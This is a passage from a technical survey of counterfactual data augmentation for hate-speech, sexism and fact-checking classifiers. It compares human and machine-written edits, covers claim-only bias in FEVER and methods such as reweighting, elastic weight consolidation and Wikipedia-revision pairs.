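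The study also reports a lower F1 for machine-written swaps than for the two programs (0.61 against 0.79), but the difference probably comes from averaging the scores in two different ways rather than from worse detection. The scores for the four separate classes of post give a macro F1 of 0.61 to 0.63 for all five classifiers, including the one trained without swaps.

The likelihood method had the smallest gaps, even though it often produced ungrammatical Dutch. It supplied 49,104 training texts, more than twice as many as any other method, so its advantage may come from the amount of data. The larger gap on toxic templates means that the classifiers now recognised a threat against some groups but missed the same threat against others. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise, but they did not test this.

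### What identity swaps show about current systems

Researchers also use identity swaps to test systems they can't retrain. Hartmann and colleagues replaced the names of minority groups with those of dominant groups in thousands of sentences and compared the scores from the five commercial services. Most minority group names raised the hate score. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ groups and small or reversed for Asian and Latino people.

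Newer classifiers often consist of a large language model and a prompt, with no training on labelled posts. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four such models on 421 HateCheck templates that differ only in which of seven groups they name. All four averaged more than 95% accuracy across the hateful and harmless classes of HateCheck. One model flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but most of its false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the identically worded templates, the model's excess false-positive rate for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, and differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared for the other models too.

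The remaining differences were mostly in missed hate speech. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. They tended to explain a hostile sentence about women as personal dislike and the identical sentence about transgender people as an attack on a group. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt did not significantly reduce either gap. False alarms could still be more common on real posts, because HateCheck's sentences are short and have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

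## Human edits against machine edits for harmful language

Sen and colleagues used human-written edits, which are expensive. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues tested whether language models could write them for much less. Human edits worked best for hate speech, and a mix of human and machine edits worked best for sexism. Many of the machine edits failed because they didn't change the label.

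### Three generators

Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained to rewrite sentences. The user chooses a type of change, such as adding a negation or replacing a word, but can't ask for a particular label. Its developers reported that 40% to 63% of its edits left the label unchanged, depending on the task.

The researchers gave written instructions to two models, a small open version of Flan-T5 with 0.8 billion parameters and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. They based the instructions on those for the crowdworkers, who were told to remove as much of the hate as possible while changing as little as possible. However, in the published prompt for sexism, they asked only for the removal of "hatespeech" and did not mention sexism, so a model could follow the prompt and still leave a polite stereotype in place.

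ChatGPT wrote about 40,000 edits and labelled about 102,000 test texts for $162 in total. The 2,247 human edits of sexist tweets cost 20 cents each, or about $450 in total, excluding any checking.

### Six training sets of equal size

The researchers started from the same sexist tweets and hate speech as in the earlier comparisons. Each task had six training sets of the same size, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. One set contained only original texts. In each of the other five, some originals were replaced with edits from a different source: people, Polyjuice, Flan-T5, ChatGPT or a random mixture of all four. As before, edits made up half of each of these five sets for hate speech and a quarter for sexism.

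The human edits had an advantage because their original collectors had checked them and discarded the invalid ones. The researchers removed machine outputs that were identical to the original text or that they recognised as refusals, but assumed all the others had changed the label. This is a fair test of full automation, but it doesn't show how well machine edits would work if people checked them.

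Sen and colleagues earlier used one out-of-domain dataset for each task. This study used three for sexism and four for hate speech, plus HateCheck. The sexism datasets were a collection of misogynistic and other posts labelled by experts, 20,000 posts from a 2023 competition on explaining why a post is sexist, and the EXIST tweets. The hate speech datasets were the SemEval tweets, posts from Reddit, posts from the social network Gab, and data from a 2020 competition on offensive language.

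### How the classifiers did on other sources

The researchers trained RoBERTa, Flan-T5 and a support vector machine five times on each set. RoBERTa did best overall. With human edits, it scored lower in-domain than with originals alone but higher on almost all the out-of-domain datasets. BERT had shown the same trade-off for sentiment, sexism and hate speech.

The additional datasets make it less likely that the earlier gains came from a quirk of EXIST or SemEval. They also include sources where abuse is less common. About 48% of the EXIST tweets are sexist, compared with 11% of the expert-labelled posts and 24% of those from the 2023 competition, so simply flagging more posts is less likely to improve a classifier's results on these datasets than it is on EXIST.

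Edits by Polyjuice and Flan-T5 gave poor out-of-domain results. ChatGPT's edits did better, and the study's abstract calls them "a close second" to human ones. But the published McNemar's tests suggest that the difference between ChatGPT's edits and human ones was sometimes large for hate speech. McNemar's test counts the texts that only one of two classifiers gets right. If one classifier alone is right on b texts and the other alone on c texts, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). The statistic can't exceed the difference between b and c, so dividing it by the total number of texts gives a minimum difference in accuracy.

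In the comparison of human and ChatGPT edits of hate speech, the test statistic ranged from 3,278 to 17,745 across the five runs, on at most 69,832 texts. If the researchers applied the test in the usual way, the two classifiers' accuracy differed by at least 4 percentage points in every run and by at least 25 in one. Such gaps are hard to reconcile with a close second place, even though the study ranks classifiers by macro F1 rather than accuracy.

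For sexism, the mixture had the highest average out-of-domain score of the trained RoBERTa classifiers. It was significantly better than ChatGPT's edits alone in four of the five runs, but the published tests don't compare it with human edits alone, so its lead over human edits is less certain.

### Edits that left the label unchanged

For each task, two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each of three generators, ChatGPT, Polyjuice and Flan-T5, without seeing the originals. The machine edits failed to change the label in 57% of cases for sexism and 70% for hate speech. ChatGPT failed much less often than the other two, in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits. Since each generator supplied a third of the sample, Polyjuice and Flan-T5 together must have failed in about 79% of their sexism edits and 84% of their hate speech edits.

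These failures put wrong labels into the training data. Edits made up only a quarter of the sexism training set and 14% of ChatGPT's edits failed, so about 3.5% of the set would have had the wrong label. For hate speech, the share would have been about 21%. This difference probably explains much of why ChatGPT's edits were a better substitute for human ones in the sexism task. With Polyjuice or Flan-T5, about 20% of the sexism labels and 42% of the hate speech labels would have been wrong.

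Many of ChatGPT's failures in the hate speech data were refusals. The task required edits in both directions, and the model often refused to turn a harmless text into a hateful one. The researchers removed answers containing the phrase "As a language model", but missed refusals that were worded differently. The training data therefore included polite statements about respect and kindness labelled as hate speech. All but 80 of the 5,759 harmless originals ended up with an edit labelled as hateful.

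The generators also differed in how much they changed the text. The table gives the average number of tokens (words or punctuation marks) that differ between an original and its edit. It also gives their similarity in meaning, measured by comparing numerical representations of the two texts from another language model, where 1 means a match.

| Source of edits | Usable edits, sexism | Usable edits, hate speech | Tokens changed, sexism | Tokens changed, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
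|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 648 | 12,262 | 2.42 | 6.68 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Polyjuice | 691 | 6,658 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Flan-T5 | 1,141 | 11,195 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| ChatGPT | 1,242 | 12,088 | 11.64 | 14.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The researchers conclude that Polyjuice and Flan-T5 change too little and ChatGPT changes too much. That fits the hate speech data, but in the sexism data people changed slightly fewer tokens than Flan-T5, so which words are changed must matter more than how many. For example, Polyjuice changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and no less sexist, although deleting "female" would have been enough to remove the sexism.

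ChatGPT's version was "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers." This changes the label but also replaces most of the sentence, so it loses part of the advantage of a minimal edit.

Wrong labels can't fully explain the results, because the mixture did best for sexism despite containing many of them. If it drew on each source in proportion to the number of usable edits, about 43% of its edits, or 11% of its training texts, had the wrong label. The mixture's greater variety may have made up for this. Failed edits may also have helped, if they often kept words such as "women" in texts labelled non-sexist and so stopped the classifier from relying too heavily on those words. The study did not test either explanation.

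### Scoring a single edit

To find out what makes an edit useful, the researchers scored each one by its pointwise V-information (PVI), a measure that Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2022. It compares the probability that a classifier gives to a text's assigned label with the probability that a similar classifier gives to that label when it sees no text:

PVI = log₂ p(label | text) − log₂ p(label | no text)

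The score is positive when the text makes its label easier to predict and negative when the text points to a different label, often because the assigned one is wrong. If the classifier gives the label a probability of 0.5 without the text, the highest possible score is 1.

One of the lowest scores in the sexism data belongs to an edit by Flan-T5. The original was "Men are more willing to take risks than women", and Flan-T5 changed "more" to "less". The training data labelled the result non-sexist, and its PVI was −1.91. Taking 0.5 as the probability without text, whose logarithm is −1:

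- −1.91 = log₂ p − (−1)
- log₂ p = −2.91
- p = 2^(−2.91) ≈ 0.13

So the classifier gave the label "non-sexist" a probability of only 13%. It was right to give the label a low probability, because the edit just reverses a stereotype about women and men. The lowest score in the hate speech data was −4.38, for a ChatGPT refusal labelled hateful. By the same calculation, that label had a probability of about 2%.

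Low scores can therefore help people decide which machine edits to check first, but a high score doesn't guarantee a correct label. The five highest-scoring hate speech edits all came from ChatGPT and contained the same insulting adjective. Four applied it to people of a particular nationality, religion or origin. The fifth applied it to the coronavirus. That edit is not hate speech, but the training data labelled it hateful, and it scored 1.01. The classifier had apparently learned to use the adjective as a shortcut for identifying hate speech, which made the wrong label easy to predict.

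The researchers also averaged PVI over the out-of-domain posts. With the mixture of edits instead of originals alone, the average rose from −0.05 to 0.10 for sexism and from −0.19 to 0.17 for hate speech. If the probability without text is again 0.5, the typical probability of the correct label (its geometric mean) rose from about 0.48 to 0.54 for sexism and from 0.44 to 0.56 for hate speech. The improvement is modest, and even the classifiers trained with edits were often unsure or wrong on posts from other sources.

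### Gender words and identity terms

A regression then related each edit's PVI to properties such as its source, its length and the kinds of words it added or removed. These properties explained about 47% of the variation in PVI for sexism and 29% for hate speech.

For sexism, deleting a gender word raised PVI by 0.14, while adding one lowered it by 0.25. After a deletion, the text is usually no longer about gender, so "non-sexist" is easy to predict. When a gender word was added, Polyjuice or Flan-T5 had often swapped it for another gender word and left the text sexist. All else equal, edits from these two generators scored about 0.29 lower than human edits, which corresponds to an 18% lower probability for the assigned label.

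For hate speech, adding an identity term raised PVI by 0.10 more in hateful edits than in harmless ones. This means the classifier could predict a hateful label more easily when the edit named a group. The same association between identity terms and hate causes classifiers to wrongly flag harmless posts about minorities. ChatGPT deleted identity terms more often than people did, so its edits could make this problem worse.

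ChatGPT's hate speech edits had higher PVI than human ones, meaning they were easier to learn, but a classifier trained on them performed worse. The researchers suggest that human edits help more because they fall nearer the boundary between the classes. This is plausible, since a classifier gains little from examples it can already label, but wrong labels in ChatGPT's edits may also explain the result.

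### ChatGPT as the classifier

The researchers also asked ChatGPT to label the test posts without further training. The prompt defined sexism or hate speech and gave a few labelled examples. ChatGPT often did better than the RoBERTa classifiers, especially on HateCheck, but its scores varied widely between datasets.

Part of this success may come from contamination, meaning that ChatGPT was trained on the test texts or their labels. Most of the test sets had been public for years. ChatGPT did poorly compared with the trained classifiers on the sexism posts from 2023, which appeared after ChatGPT's release. This supports the contamination explanation, but it is only one dataset, and its definition of sexism may also have matched the prompt less well.

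In the hate speech tests, ChatGPT didn't always answer in the requested format, and the researchers counted every unclear answer as "not hateful". On the largest hate speech dataset, 52% of its answers were unclear, and on another, 34% were. The researchers reported that leaving these posts out didn't change the results significantly. But a prompted model that gives no usable answer for half the posts would need more work before a site could use it.

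### Whether newer models write valid edits

*Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023) reports the same difficulties in generating counterfactual tweets for a study of how moderators use explanations of anti-Asian hate speech. Polyjuice often distorted a tweet's meaning or produced nonsense, while ChatGPT refused some requests and rewrote other tweets far more than necessary.

*LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2024) found that language models changed the label less reliably for hate speech and inference than for sentiment. Training with human edits also worked much better than training with machine edits. Having another model check the labels may not solve this. Models given deliberately mislabelled texts tended to agree with the wrong labels. GPT-4 did so less often, but it strongly preferred its own edits, possibly because they contained no harmful language.

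By contrast, one study by Younus, Qureshi and Caton (2024), *Inclusive Counterfactual Generation*, reports that hate speech classifiers trained on machine edits can outperform those trained on human edits. They argue that minimal human edits often leave offensive wording in texts labelled harmless, and they had language models write more inclusive versions instead. Their result may therefore be due as much to the different aim of the edits as to language models being better editors.

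Adding abuse remains harder than removing it. In *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Energy-based Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy*, Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to turn 300 harmless Reddit comments into hate speech with Flan-T5. When they used prompting alone, a classifier labelled 11% of the results abusive and 3% hateful. Their method, GENES, raised these figures to 50% and 35%. It generates many candidates and keeps those that stay close to the original but that a classifier rates as more abusive.

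Even these rates depend on which judge is used. GPT-4o-mini, a newer language model, rated only 26% of the GENES results toxic. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) found that measured success rates for news, sentiment and inference edits also varied with the judging model. The judge that best matched human judgements was unrelated to the model that wrote the edits and had no special training on the task. GENES uses a classifier to guide its edits, so a similar classifier is likely to overestimate their success.

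Supranes and colleagues also read the edits and found that they mostly added insults or an aggressive tone without attacking a protected group. The effect on classifiers was mixed. They trained RoBERTa-large on 1,000 hateful and 4,000 harmless comments, then added 800 machine-written hateful texts. The false positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall, because half the posts in each out-of-domain test were harmful:

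| Added to the training data | In-domain macro F1 | AbuseEval macro F1 | AbuseEval false positive rate | LatentHate macro F1 | LatentHate false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| New texts by GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Edits by GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Edits by GENES | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

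Scores improved on the AbuseEval tweets, where general insults count as abuse, but fell on the LatentHate tweets, where a post has to attack a social group to count as hateful. False alarms rose on both. GPT-4o-mini's edits did no better than entirely new texts it wrote, so these results offer no evidence that pairing a text with its original helped. Much of the change may come from raising the hateful share of the training data from 20% to 31%. The study did not include human edits for comparison.

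When GENES used a classifier trained on LatentHate to guide its edits, its score on the LatentHate test rose from 0.58 to 0.65, still below the 0.68 without any added texts. It evidently helps when the edits and the test define hate the same way, but matching the definitions requires labelled data from the new source, and augmentation is meant to reduce the need for such data.

Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) say in *ToxiGAN* that safety training makes large language models produce bland or sanitised text when asked for abuse, so they use a language model to write only neutral texts and train separate small models to write the toxic ones. Across four datasets, this gave better average results than other forms of augmentation, including texts from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. But the method produces new texts rather than counterfactual pairs.

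Progress is clearer on tasks that don't involve abusive language. Wang and colleagues gave the language model feedback after each failed attempt and let it try again, which nearly doubled the rate at which its edits changed a classifier's prediction. More attempts should help when a model has misunderstood the label, as with the reversed stereotype about risk, but are less likely to help when it refuses to write the text.

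### Neutral versions of hateful memes

Refusals are not a problem if a project only removes hate. For ethical reasons, Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025) only removed hate from the memes they edited in *Labels or Input?*, which came from Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset. A meme can combine an ordinary photograph with a hateful caption, and a classifier may then learn to associate the people in the photograph with hate.

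A language model first used written descriptions of the images to find memes in which only the caption was hateful. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each caption to suit the image without the hate, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a new meme from the description and the new caption. This gave 2,479 neutral memes. Like the sexism edits, they all belong to the harmless class, but they are more likely to still include the targeted group because the new image is meant to show the same scene.

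Singh and colleagues report that adding these memes improved classifiers of both text and images, but the training set also grew from about 9,560 memes to 11,060. Each set was half hateful and half harmless, so the larger one must also have contained hundreds more of the original hateful memes, which may account for some of the gain. The new images could also give classifiers another shortcut, because every machine-made meme in the training data was harmless.

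### Trained classifiers against current models

It is still unclear whether a classifier trained on edits does better than a current language model with a good prompt. On HateCheck, the four models that Wang and Song prompted did at least as well as the last classifier that Vidgen and colleagues trained, but the concern about contamination applies to these models too.

Evidence beyond HateCheck is less favourable to prompting. Ehsani Oskouie, Chance and colleagues compared language models with GPT-4 and with dedicated tools such as Perspective, and concluded that large language models were worse than earlier methods at detecting toxicity. GPT-4 is several generations behind the best models of 2026, though, and toxicity is broader than hate speech or sexism. A useful comparison would test the language model on posts written after its training data ends and include the labelling rules in its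 prompt. It would also report false positives on posts that mention women or minorities, because macro F1 alone can hide them.

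## Balanced claim and evidence pairs for fact checking

A fact-checking classifier reads a claim together with evidence, and the correct verdict depends on how the two relate. An editor can therefore reverse the verdict by changing only the evidence, whereas changing the label of a sexist or hateful post requires changing the post itself. Researchers have used this to build test sets on which a classifier that ignores the evidence can do no better than chance, and later to train classifiers to use the evidence.

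### How FEVER's claims give away their verdicts

Much of this research uses FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. Annotators received a sentence from the introduction of a popular page and wrote short claims from it, each stating one fact. They then altered the claims in six ways: paraphrasing them, negating them, making them more general, making them more specific, and replacing something in them with a similar or a dissimilar thing. In a separate stage, annotators who did not know the source sentence marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two verdicts, they also recorded the sentences they used as evidence.

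When altering claims in trials, most annotators struggled to negate them except by adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues had the interface highlight that word to discourage its use. Negations still became a sign of false claims. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that 83% of training claims containing "did not" are refuted, compared with only 20% of all training claims. The share is between 87% and 90% for "yet to", "refused to" and "failed to", so the highlighting may simply have moved annotators on to other negative phrases.

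A classifier can therefore guess many verdicts without reading any evidence, a weakness known as claim-only bias. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) trained RoBERTa on the claims alone and reached 61.5% accuracy on the three labels, against 88.9% with evidence. Without the "not enough information" claims, accuracy was 79.1% from the claims alone and 92.2% with evidence. Random guessing would give about 33% with three labels and 50% with two, so the claim alone accounts for half of the improvement over chance in the first case and more than two-thirds in the second.

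Some of this claim-only accuracy could come from world knowledge rather than wording, since a model may have learned from other text that a claim is false. To separate the two, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice. It scored 57.3% when it started from word representations learned on other text, which carry some factual knowledge, and 54.1% when it started from random ones. Most of its advantage over guessing therefore came from patterns in FEVER's claims. BERT, which was pretrained on text that included Wikipedia, scored 61.7% from the claim alone and may have relied more on factual knowledge.

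Stored knowledge is a poor substitute for evidence because facts change. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to ever win Wimbledon, which was true until she won in July 2019. A fact checker should change its verdict once her Wikipedia page is updated, but a classifier that relies on memory or on the phrase "failed to" won't.

### Four pairs from one fact

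Schuster and colleagues built a test set, the Symmetric test set, in which the claim alone reveals nothing. They started from a claim and its evidence in FEVER, then wrote a new claim and new evidence that stand in the same relation to each other but state a contrary fact. Combining both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four pairs:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth "is an English actor and director" | Evidence: Tim Roth "is an American actor and director" |
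|---|---|---|
| Claim: "Tim Roth is an English actor" | Supported (the original pair) | Refuted |
| Claim: "Tim Roth is an American actor" | Refuted | Supported |

The new evidence is false, but that doesn't matter, because the task is to judge the claim against the evidence given. Each claim is supported once and refuted once, which limits what a claim-only model can score:

- If the verdict f(c) depends only on the claim c, it is the same for both pairs that contain c. Their correct labels differ, so f(c) is right for at most one of them.
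- Every claim in the set occurs in exactly two such pairs, so the model is right on at most half of the set.

The same argument applies to a model that reads only the evidence.

The set contains 956 pairs, built from 99 supported and 140 refuted originals. Two people relabelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases.

### How far the classifiers fell

Schuster and colleagues tested three classifiers trained on FEVER: BERT, an older neural network called ESIM, and NSMN, the leading system in FEVER's competition. They also trained BERT and ESIM with a correction for the giveaway phrases, which the table calls reweighting. These are accuracies in per cent on supported and refuted pairs:

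| Classifier | FEVER | Symmetric, new pairs | FEVER, reweighted | Symmetric, new pairs, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | 84.6 | 61.6 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 59.3 |
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 | not tested | not tested |

Without the correction, accuracy fell by 23 to 28 points, to between 56% and 59%. These scores cover only the three new pairs in each group of four, so the 50% limit for the full group does not apply. In the new pairs, the original claim appears once, with its verdict reversed, and the new claim appears twice, once with each verdict. A claim-only classifier that gave every original claim its FEVER verdict would get the first of these pairs wrong and one of the other two right, scoring 33%. The actual scores therefore suggest that the classifiers made some use of the evidence.

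The choice of original pairs also affects how far accuracy falls. Schuster and colleagues picked only pairs that NSMN had classified correctly, so including those originals would raise its accuracy on the whole set to about 69%, still 13 points below its accuracy on FEVER.

### Correcting the training data without new examples

Schuster and colleagues considered a large training set of balanced pairs too expensive to write, so they changed how much each existing example counts. Example i gets an extra weight αᵢ of zero or more, and its error counts 1 + αᵢ times in training. For each phrase j and label c, they define the bias as

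b(j, c) = (total weight of claims with phrase j and label c) / (total weight of claims with phrase j)

They then choose the weights that minimise the sum, over all phrases, of each phrase's largest bias towards any label. A penalty keeps the weights from growing too large. Suppose 100 claims contain "did not" and 83 of them are refuted. To bring the refuted share down to a third, the other 17 claims would each have to count almost ten times. On the real data, reweighting lowered the share from 83% to 35%.

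Accuracy on the new pairs rose by only 3.4 points for ESIM and 3.3 for BERT, while accuracy on FEVER fell by 4.8 and 1.6 points. When Schuster, Shah and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment five times with newer code, average accuracy on the new pairs rose from 57.5% to 61.6% and accuracy on FEVER no longer fell. BERT still scored about 24 points lower on the new pairs than on FEVER.

Another approach, called a product of experts, trains a claim-only classifier beside the main one and multiplies their probabilities before computing the error. When the claim-only classifier is confident and correct on an example, the main classifier learns little from that example, so it learns mostly from examples where the claim alone is not enough. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) used this method to raise BERT's accuracy on the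 Symmetric test from 56.5% to 66.3%.

Later tests found smaller gains. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) averaged five runs and measured a rise from 57.9% to 61.7%, with a loss of 2.5 points on FEVER. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), a variant that replaces the claim-only classifier with a small, weak model gained about five points and lost almost four. All these methods change the importance of examples already in FEVER, which rarely contains the same claim with two different verdicts.

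### Training on balanced pairs

Balanced pairs supply those missing cases. Thorne and Vlachos used a later version of the Symmetric set, with 708 pairs for training and 712 for testing. They trained each classifier on FEVER and then fine-tuned it on the 708 pairs. Later projects collected far more contrasting evidence from Wikipedia's revisions, or had language models write the claims.

Fine-tuning on so few examples can make a classifier lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, Thorne and Vlachos used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes changes to a classifier's parameters costly in proportion to their importance for the first task. Fine-tuning then minimises

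L(θ) = L_FT(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

- L_FT(θ) is the ordinary error on the 708 balanced pairs. Alone, it would let the parameters θ move wherever these pairs pull them.
- θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after training on FEVER, so (θᵢ − θᵢ*)² grows as fine-tuning moves the parameter away from that value.
- Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the classifier's predictions on FEVER depend on parameter i. Thorne and Vlachos estimated it from the squared gradients on a sample of 2,000 FEVER examples.
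- λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. A value of zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

If one parameter has a Fisher information of 10 and another has 0.1, changing the first adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as the same change to the second. Fine-tuning therefore mostly changes parameters that matter little for FEVER. Setting every Fᵢ to 1 gives standard L2 regularisation, which penalises changes to all parameters equally.

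Thorne and Vlachos compared these options with simply merging the 708 pairs into the FEVER training data. The accuracies are averages over five runs:

| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, Symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| Pairs merged into FEVER | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Fine-tuning with L2 | 79.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 91.0 |
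| Fine-tuning with EWC | 82.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |

The starting scores on the Symmetric test are higher than in the earlier studies, probably in part because the later version of the test includes the original pairs. The scores are therefore comparable only within this table.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised BERT's Symmetric score by 12 points and lowered its FEVER score by 8. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), BERT gained 10 points on Symmetric and lost under 5 on FEVER, while RoBERTa gained 11 and lost 3. Thorne and Vlachos also varied the learning rate and λ, and found that models trained with EWC lost less on FEVER for the same gain on Symmetric.

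Much of the forgetting may come from a change in labels. The balanced pairs are labelled only supported or refuted, while a third of FEVER's test claims lack enough information for either label. A classifier fine-tuned on the pairs probably predicts "not enough information" less often, and Thorne and Vlachos attribute the forgetting to this change. Film-review classifiers, by contrast, lost in-domain accuracy because they stopped using shortcuts that worked on the original data. Adding some claims without enough information to the fine-tuning pairs might have prevented part of the loss, but Thorne and Vlachos did not try this.

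Merging the pairs into the training data deserves more credit than Thorne and Vlachos give it. They call the improvements modest, which is fair for BERT, but RoBERTa gained almost nine points with no loss on FEVER. The pairs made up only about half a per cent of the merged data, so the gain can't come from having more examples.

The improvement may still come partly from the source of the pairs, since the same team wrote the training and test pairs by the same procedure. Classifiers trained on edited film reviews also did best on other edited reviews. Thorne and Vlachos did not test on fact-checking data from another source. Their results show that 708 pairs can largely remove claim-only bias on this test, but not that the classifiers would check other claims better.

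### Why a two-part input changes what an edit does

In abuse detection, breaking the link between unedited words and the label has a drawback, because some of those words, such as "should not" in the edited sexist tweets, help make the original abusive. A balanced set of claims and evidence also removes the link between every word of the claim and the verdict, but this is desirable in fact checking because no word in a claim should determine whether the evidence supports it.

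The classifier must then learn the relation between the two texts, which some classifiers can't represent. One example is a classifier that adds a score for the claim to a score for the evidence and outputs "supported" when the total is positive. If the two claims score a and a′, and the two pieces of evidence score b and b′, labeling the Tim Roth pairs correctly requires a + b and a′ + b′ to be positive, and a + b′ and a′ + b to be negative. But the first two totals and the last two have the same sum, a + a′ + b + b′, which can't be both positive and negative, so the classifier gets at most three of the four pairs right. Logistic regression on separate word counts has this form. It gained a great deal from edited film reviews, where single words such as "dull" indicate the label, but it could not learn fact checking from balanced pairs.

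Joshi and He's warning about incomplete edits still applies to the relation between claim and evidence. A classifier trained only on pairs like Tim Roth's could learn to compare nationalities and neglect dates. That may be why, in natural language inference, which also has a two-part input, models trained on edited examples relied less on a shortcut but generalised no better than models trained on ordinary examples.

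### Claim-only verdicts in recent systems

Claim-only bias also affects datasets other than FEVER. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression using only the words of the claims in four newer datasets, most of which contain real-world claims. The model's macro F1 was 6.5 to 26.7 points above random guessing. The gain was largest on social media posts about the climate, where the model also beat the two best systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition, both of which retrieve evidence.

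Large language models make such results harder to interpret because they retain so many facts from training. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims sampled from AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims checked against the web. It classified 81.0% correctly from the claim alone and 87.3% with the correct evidence, a difference of only four claims. With evidence found by a simple word-matching search, it classified only 38.1% correctly. The evidence clearly affected the model's answers, but its high claim-only score could come from memory, the wording of the claims or both.

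Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested reliance on evidence by deleting the sentences a model had cited and asking it again. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs made by deletion. Each FEVER claim appeared once with its evidence and its usual verdict, and once without the evidence and with the verdict "not enough information". As in the Symmetric set, the same claim then has two labels, but nobody has to write anything. The table compares this with training on the undeleted versions only. "Accuracy kept" is the share of the original accuracy that remained after the first deletion, and should be close to zero:

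| Test data | Accuracy, no deletion pairs | Accuracy, with deletion pairs | Accuracy kept, no deletion pairs | Accuracy kept, with deletion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (in-domain) | 96.1% | 95.7% | 89% | 1% |
| SciFact, scientific claims | 91.1% | 89.4% | 86% | 8% |
| Climate-FEVER, climate claims | 84.8% | 74.9% | 92% | 4% |
| Check-COVID, claims about COVID-19 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 87% | 7% |

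The pairs nearly eliminated verdicts given without evidence, even on claims from other sources. Part of this improvement was to be expected, however, because Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's "not enough information" claims. The model trained without deletion pairs therefore never saw that verdict as a correct answer and had little reason to give it.

Out-of-domain accuracy fell on all three datasets, by ten points on Climate-FEVER, whereas edits to film reviews had raised it. Some of this loss may come from reasonable predictions that the evidence was insufficient, which counted as errors because every test claim was labelled supported or refuted. Climate-FEVER's evidence consists of isolated sentences from different pages, which may explain some of these predictions.

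Models also learn less from deletion than from reversal. A model could pass this test by checking whether relevant evidence is present and then choosing between "supported" and "refuted" from the claim alone. Such a model would fail on the Tim Roth pairs, where evidence is always present and only its content determines the verdict.

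## Fact checking trained on Wikipedia revisions

Thorne and Vlachos had only 708 balanced pairs for training, because people had to write them. Wikipedia offers far more contrasting evidence, since editors continually change the facts in its articles and the site saves every old version. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) used these revisions to build VitaminC, a dataset of 488,904 claim and evidence pairs. Adding it to FEVER made classifiers much better at judging misleading claims and lowered their FEVER scores by less than a point.

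### From a Wikipedia edit to four pairs

Schuster and colleagues started with the 5,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles of January 2020, the articles they linked to, and every article used in FEVER. They took up to 500 recent revisions of each and later added articles about COVID-19, for a total of about 200 million revisions. Most revisions change only grammar, wording or formatting, so they used a BERT classifier to select the edited sentences most likely to contain a factual change. Annotators examined 304,671 of these and found a factual change in 107,056 (35%), not counting rewordings such as replacing "stringent" with "drastic".

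A team of 70 native English speakers then wrote claims about the factual changes. Where possible, they wrote two for each revision, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. One revision updated the sales of Toyota's Prius hybrid cars:

| | Old evidence: 4.7 million sold, 66.8% of the company's total | New evidence: 5.264 million sold, 65.4% of the company's total |
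|---|---|---|
| Claim: Prius sold less than 5 million units, over 65.5% of the total | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: Prius sold more than 5 million units, less than 65.5% of the total | Refuted | Supported |

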